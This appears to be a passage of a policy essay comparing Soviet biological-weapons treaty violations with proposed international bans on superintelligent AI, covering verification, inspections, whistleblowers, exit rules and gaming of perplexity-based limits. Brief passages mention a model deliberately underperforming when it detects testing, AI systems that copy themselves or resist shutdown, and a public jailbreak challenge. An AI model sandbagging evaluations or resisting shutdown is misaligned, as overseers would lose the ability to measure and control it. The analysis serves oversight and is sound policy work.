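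Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker thought that checks built into AI chips could face difficulties no worse than those of nuclear verification if governments prepared in time. However, an earlier nuclear system, which concentrated on the sites that governments declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker also considered only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, so this optimism applies to the first two rows of the table of bans and hardly at all to research or copied models.

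### Where the comparison fails

Biological weapons had no commercial value, although much of the equipment for making them did. AI development is itself a major industry. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Governments that banned biological weapons gave up something their generals mostly did not want, but a government that banned frontier AI would face opposition from some of its largest companies. It would also have much more reason to insist that its rivals were complying too.

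*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, lists three other differences from earlier arms control. The first is that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas one computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This is a good contrast with chemical weapons but a weaker one with biological weapons, since vaccine makers also grow dangerous microbes. The second difference, speed, is a stronger point. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work after almost thirty years, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The third is that AI inspectors would be hard to recruit, since international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

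The biggest difference is what a successful cheat would gain. Zilinskas wrote that it was "not obvious" how the Soviet Union would have used its biological weapons in any of the wars it planned for. CISSM's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of his book with Leitenberg, states that the programme "added nothing to the country's security". Other countries could therefore fail to stop the violation for years without suffering much. A secret lead in AI might be far more useful, both economically and militarily, and if it lasted, other countries might have no chance to respond.

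This makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the threat of punishment more believable. The United States was not going to resume making anthrax bombs because of Biopreparat. But if the United States or China caught the other secretly training a banned model, the country that discovered the violation would very likely resume its own development at once, without needing a vote in the Security Council.

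The simple game of detection and punishment shows how these two effects compare. In the basic example, each year of mutual compliance was worth 3, a year of cheating was worth 4, and a year after the agreement collapsed was worth 1. Suppose that for AI, a year of cheating is worth 10 and a year after collapse is worth 0, because both countries would then be in a dangerous race. With the same weight on the future, compliance is the better choice if a cheat faces at least a 26 per cent chance each year of being caught and punished, compared with less than 6 per cent in the basic example. But when collapse hardly hurt the cheat, as in the Soviet case, even certain detection was not enough to make compliance the better choice.

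These payoffs are invented, and the game assumes that cheating never leads to a final victory. With a 26 per cent chance of punishment each year, a cheat has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through two years unpunished. If two years were enough to gain a decisive lead, a government might well take the risk, and detection after that would come too late.

Whether a government would cheat also depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is to itself. The Soviet leaders did not think that their own biological weapons might endanger them, even after the accident at Sverdlovsk. Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence think that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. A government that agreed would have its own reason to comply, much like the many states that never saw a use for biological weapons. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would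 have a strong reason to cheat. Other countries could not tell from a government's public statements which view it held.

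## How do proposed AI bans guard against secret violation?

Public calls for bans on AI development leave the problem of cheating to later negotiations. A detailed draft agreement from November 2025 would put inspectors inside declared data centres, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention never put any inside laboratories. But the draft would let the United States or China block an inspection of a suspected secret site, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation in the Security Council.

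### Calls that leave the checking for later

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The organisers give examples of what could be prohibited, such as AI systems that can copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down, but do not endorse any particular prohibition. They write that a treaty would need "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee it, but do not explain what the auditors would examine or what would happen if a government turned them away.

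The organisers would leave it to national governments to license AI developers and punish violations. That could work against a company that breaks the rules. But in the Soviet case the government itself was the violator, so no Soviet regulator would have punished the 15th Directorate.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, which now has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not mention verification. That is understandable in a one-sentence petition, but it means the signatories have agreed on when to lift the ban without agreeing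 on how to check compliance.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier appeal by scientists, did propose a penalty. It came out of a 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It would make a country's access to global markets depend on whether its regulations met a common standard, "as determined by an international audit". Governments could impose this penalty without going through the Security Council, and it would hurt any country that sells AI products. But the audit would examine regulations, and a government can pass a law that meets the standard and then break it in secret.

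Some red lines would also be hard to define. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a ban on AI systems that advise on weapons of mass destruction. The same answer could be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, depending on what they already know and intend to do. Article I of the Convention has a similar problem, because whether a country may hold a microbe depends partly on what it is for.

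The table compares the red lines call and three more detailed proposals with the main weaknesses in the Soviet case.

| Weakness in the Soviet case | Red lines call | Draft agreement of 2025 | Papers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right of access | An independent body, with powers to be decided | Constant monitoring of declared sites; inspections of suspected ones | Scher adds international search warrants |
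| A veto on investigation | Not addressed | The United States and China each have one | Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches |
| Research left out | Left to negotiators | Bans or monitors research that leads towards superintelligence | Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban |
| No answer to a proven breach | Penalties under national law | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* relies mainly on reputation |
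| Reliance on defectors | Not addressed | Legal protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Scher adds cash rewards |

### The limits in the draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and want to stop its development for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be those two countries. A Coalition Technical Body would handle daily monitoring.

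The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, because many of these models are freely available and nobody can recall them.

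Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised development above these limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would not have to prove why somebody broke the limits. The experts who visited Koltsovo had no such rule, and although they could see smallpox research, they could not prove what it was for.

To enforce the limits, monitors would need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Somebody with an exempt cluster could therefore break the lower limit easily but the upper one only slowly.

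Each government would have 120 days to find and register all the larger clusters in its territory. This deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft's appendix allows two years for finding the smallest of these clusters. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The paper argues that this work on old chips is worthwhile even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By its figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level in under three hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months.

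The same figures apply to chips that a government has declared. Like the Soviet reserve factories, a monitored data centre could switch to banned work if its owner threw the inspectors out. The paper acknowledges that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejects this because people could no longer use existing AI systems, and it expresses optimism that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production so that no country can build up a large reserve and then leave.

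### Who could stop an inspection?

The draft would give foreign inspectors much better access to declared sites than anyone had to Biopreparat. Inspectors could be stationed there permanently, with cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a declared task to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If these methods could not show that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

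The draft makes an exception for military and intelligence sites, allowing "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and relying more on automated checks. The paper argues that this would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, which is probably right. But a government would have good reason to put a secret project at such a site, as Russia's closed military institutes suggest.

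The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A government that suspected another of a violation could request one, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country, many more than the three or seven that Khrushchev and the Americans argued over in 1963.

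However, the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Any new Council member would get a veto too. The host country would also have to approve the individual inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of approved names to prevent delays.

This is an odd result, because a medium-sized training run can't start unless the same two governments agree to it. Yet if one suspects the other of a secret project and they disagree about an inspection, the inspection doesn't happen and the project can continue.

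Governments accepted a stricter rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, though nobody has ever asked for one. The draft requires consensus on the view that no agreement is possible unless it suits both leading powers. It is written in the expectation that the United States and China will rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and it would forbid governments to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide activities from them. That is an improvement on the Biological Weapons Convention, but satellites photographed the compound at Sverdlovsk for years without showing what was inside.

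If a government raised a concern, the suspected government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Soviet Foreign Ministry would have met the five-day deadline in March 1980, when it answered the first American protest about Sverdlovsk in three days with the false story about contaminated meat.

### Informants

To encourage people like Pasechnik to come forward, the draft would require governments to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, and to offer them asylum and safe passage. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such protection. A government running a secret programme would presumably ignore the ban on retaliation, so the promise of asylum from other countries matters more.

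Whistleblowers could report anonymously to the technical body, which would have to protect their identities. But another clause requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. The draft does not explain how the body could do both. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the Chinese government would apparently receive the report and might work out who sent it. The engineer would be safer going to a foreign embassy, as Pasechnik did.

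The same clause could discourage governments from sharing intelligence. In the 1980s the United States could not present all its evidence on Sverdlovsk without exposing its sources. Under the draft, an American tip about a Chinese site would go straight to China.

### Watching researchers

The Convention does not mention research, but according to the draft, an AI agreement has to restrict it. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an exempt cluster of 16 chips that needs two years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in nine days four years from now. The draft would ban or control research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. It would permit research on specific applications such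 as medical diagnosis.

In June 2026, Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, examined how governments could check compliance with such a ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups with little money. Companies and researchers whose permitted work was close to the banned kind would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring.

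An AI system could read all of a declared organisation's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see company secrets. Auditors could work on site full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publication, and use computers that record what they do. In the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their own phones.

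Scher also suggests teaching researchers what the ban covers and how to report violations. This would cost little, and the Soviet case suggests it could matter, since Biopreparat's scientists said nobody had told them about the Convention. National leaders could also announce that banned research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it.

Secret projects are harder to check because inspectors do not know where to go. Scher proposes using interviews, undercover operations, search warrants, lie detectors and payments to informants, though scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Soviet defectors could expect no comparable reward, though it is hard to know whether money would have led one to defect sooner.

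His most promising idea is for inspectors to review all the code that runs in large data centres, which would not require finding a secret laboratory. A group with a few hidden chips might invent a better training method, but would probably need a large data centre to get the full benefit. Inspectors there could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. Biopreparat would have faced a similar problem if it could have produced its new strains only in factories with resident foreign inspectors.

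This check would fail if the group also had a large secret data centre, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem. Secret data centres would become more dangerous as AI systems took over research, because a secret project might then need only chips and no staff who might reveal it.

Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, it mostly applies to researchers who can choose their work. Biopreparat's staff were obeying their government when they broke the bioweapons ban, and a state AI project could also present its work as a legal duty.

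The monitoring would have serious drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could use it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that it could leak secrets. He considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky measures. Constant surveillance of researchers' computers is much more intrusive than such programmes. The draft agreement would add interviews by American and Chinese officials and checks on where former AI researchers work.

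The draft accepts that its plan could help authoritarian governments, but argues that the present course is worse. It says that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and the ban would prevent it, but weaker if the ban fails, because governments would then have new surveillance powers and somebody might still build superintelligence in secret.

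### After a violation

The draft has a much tougher response to cheating than the Convention does. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions. The Council works by consensus, so the accused government could presumably veto these measures if it was a member. But any government with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project could act alone. It could sabotage the project by cyberattack or destroy the data centre from the air, after first trying measures such as sanctions, or immediately in an emergency. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

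According to the proposal, leaving such threats unspoken, as most treaties do, would make them less effective. The proposal also limits the use of force. A government would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, avoid unnecessary harm to civilians, and stop once the danger had passed.

Their examples are the cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so each might doubt that the other would risk a war by bombing its data centres. The draft may therefore be better at stopping smaller countries than at holding its two leading members to their promises. Economic sanctions would be a more believable threat, although the United States imposed none on the Soviet Union even after Pasechnik had described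 Biopreparat.

The paper mentions an alternative that would not require an attack. The two governments could build switches into declared data centres that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. If one government cheated, the other could respond immediately, without a vote. The switches would not work on hidden chips, but the cheat would still lose all its declared ones. The draft leaves this option out. Governments would need great confidence in the technology before letting a rival switch off part of their economy.

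Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) assumes that no such switches exist. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. The Soviet experience makes this doubtful, because secrecy protected the Soviet Union's reputation for years, and Britain and the United States then kept Pasechnik's evidence quiet.

### Leaving instead of cheating

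Finke mainly discusses how an agreement should end. He recommends limiting training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up.

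The 2025 draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of AI chips. A country that left could still be attacked if it seemed to be developing superintelligence.

A strict exit rule makes open withdrawal less likely, but it may make cheating more attractive. A government that had changed its mind could keep its chips by staying in the agreement and starting a secret project. Finke's shorter notice would give such a government a legal way out, though other countries would have less time to prepare. He acknowledges that the fixed term creates a different risk, because developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of activity. Much of that preparation might be legal, and it would look a good deal like Soviet mobilisation capacity.

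The conditions for relaxing a limit could also be manipulated. If relaxing it required a low number of AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause some. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days after the developer opened the challenge to the public.

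### Can a limit on ability be clear?

According to the draft, limiting what AI systems can do would be preferable, but it limits the computing that goes into them because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the chief scientist, Pachocki, wanted companies to share a measure called perplexity. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become. Laboratories would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

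Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual words probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit would prohibit models from scoring below a set number. The score has some appeal as a shared limit because it is a single number, anyone with access to the model can calculate it, and it usually improves smoothly as models grow.

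But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity might therefore just lead companies to do more of this training.

A company could also game the measure. Suppose models must score at least 8 and the company's model scores 6. The company could raise the score to about 8.6 by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by 0.7 and spreading the remaining 0.3 evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The model would still rank the words in the same order, so if it always chose the top-ranked word, its answers would not change.

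Inspectors would notice this trick if they could examine the code, but might not if they received only the scores. Negotiators could also add tests of programming, scientific research or other abilities, which would cover some of what perplexity misses. Companies would then have to agree on which tests to use and what score was too high on each, and revise the tests as models improved. A model that detected that it was being tested could also deliberately do badly.

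OpenAI proposes an agreement between laboratories, which would not by itself bind a government with its own secret project. Even among companies, a limit on test scores would cover only the models they submit for testing. Companies already keep some of their strongest models for internal use, and a company that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker one.
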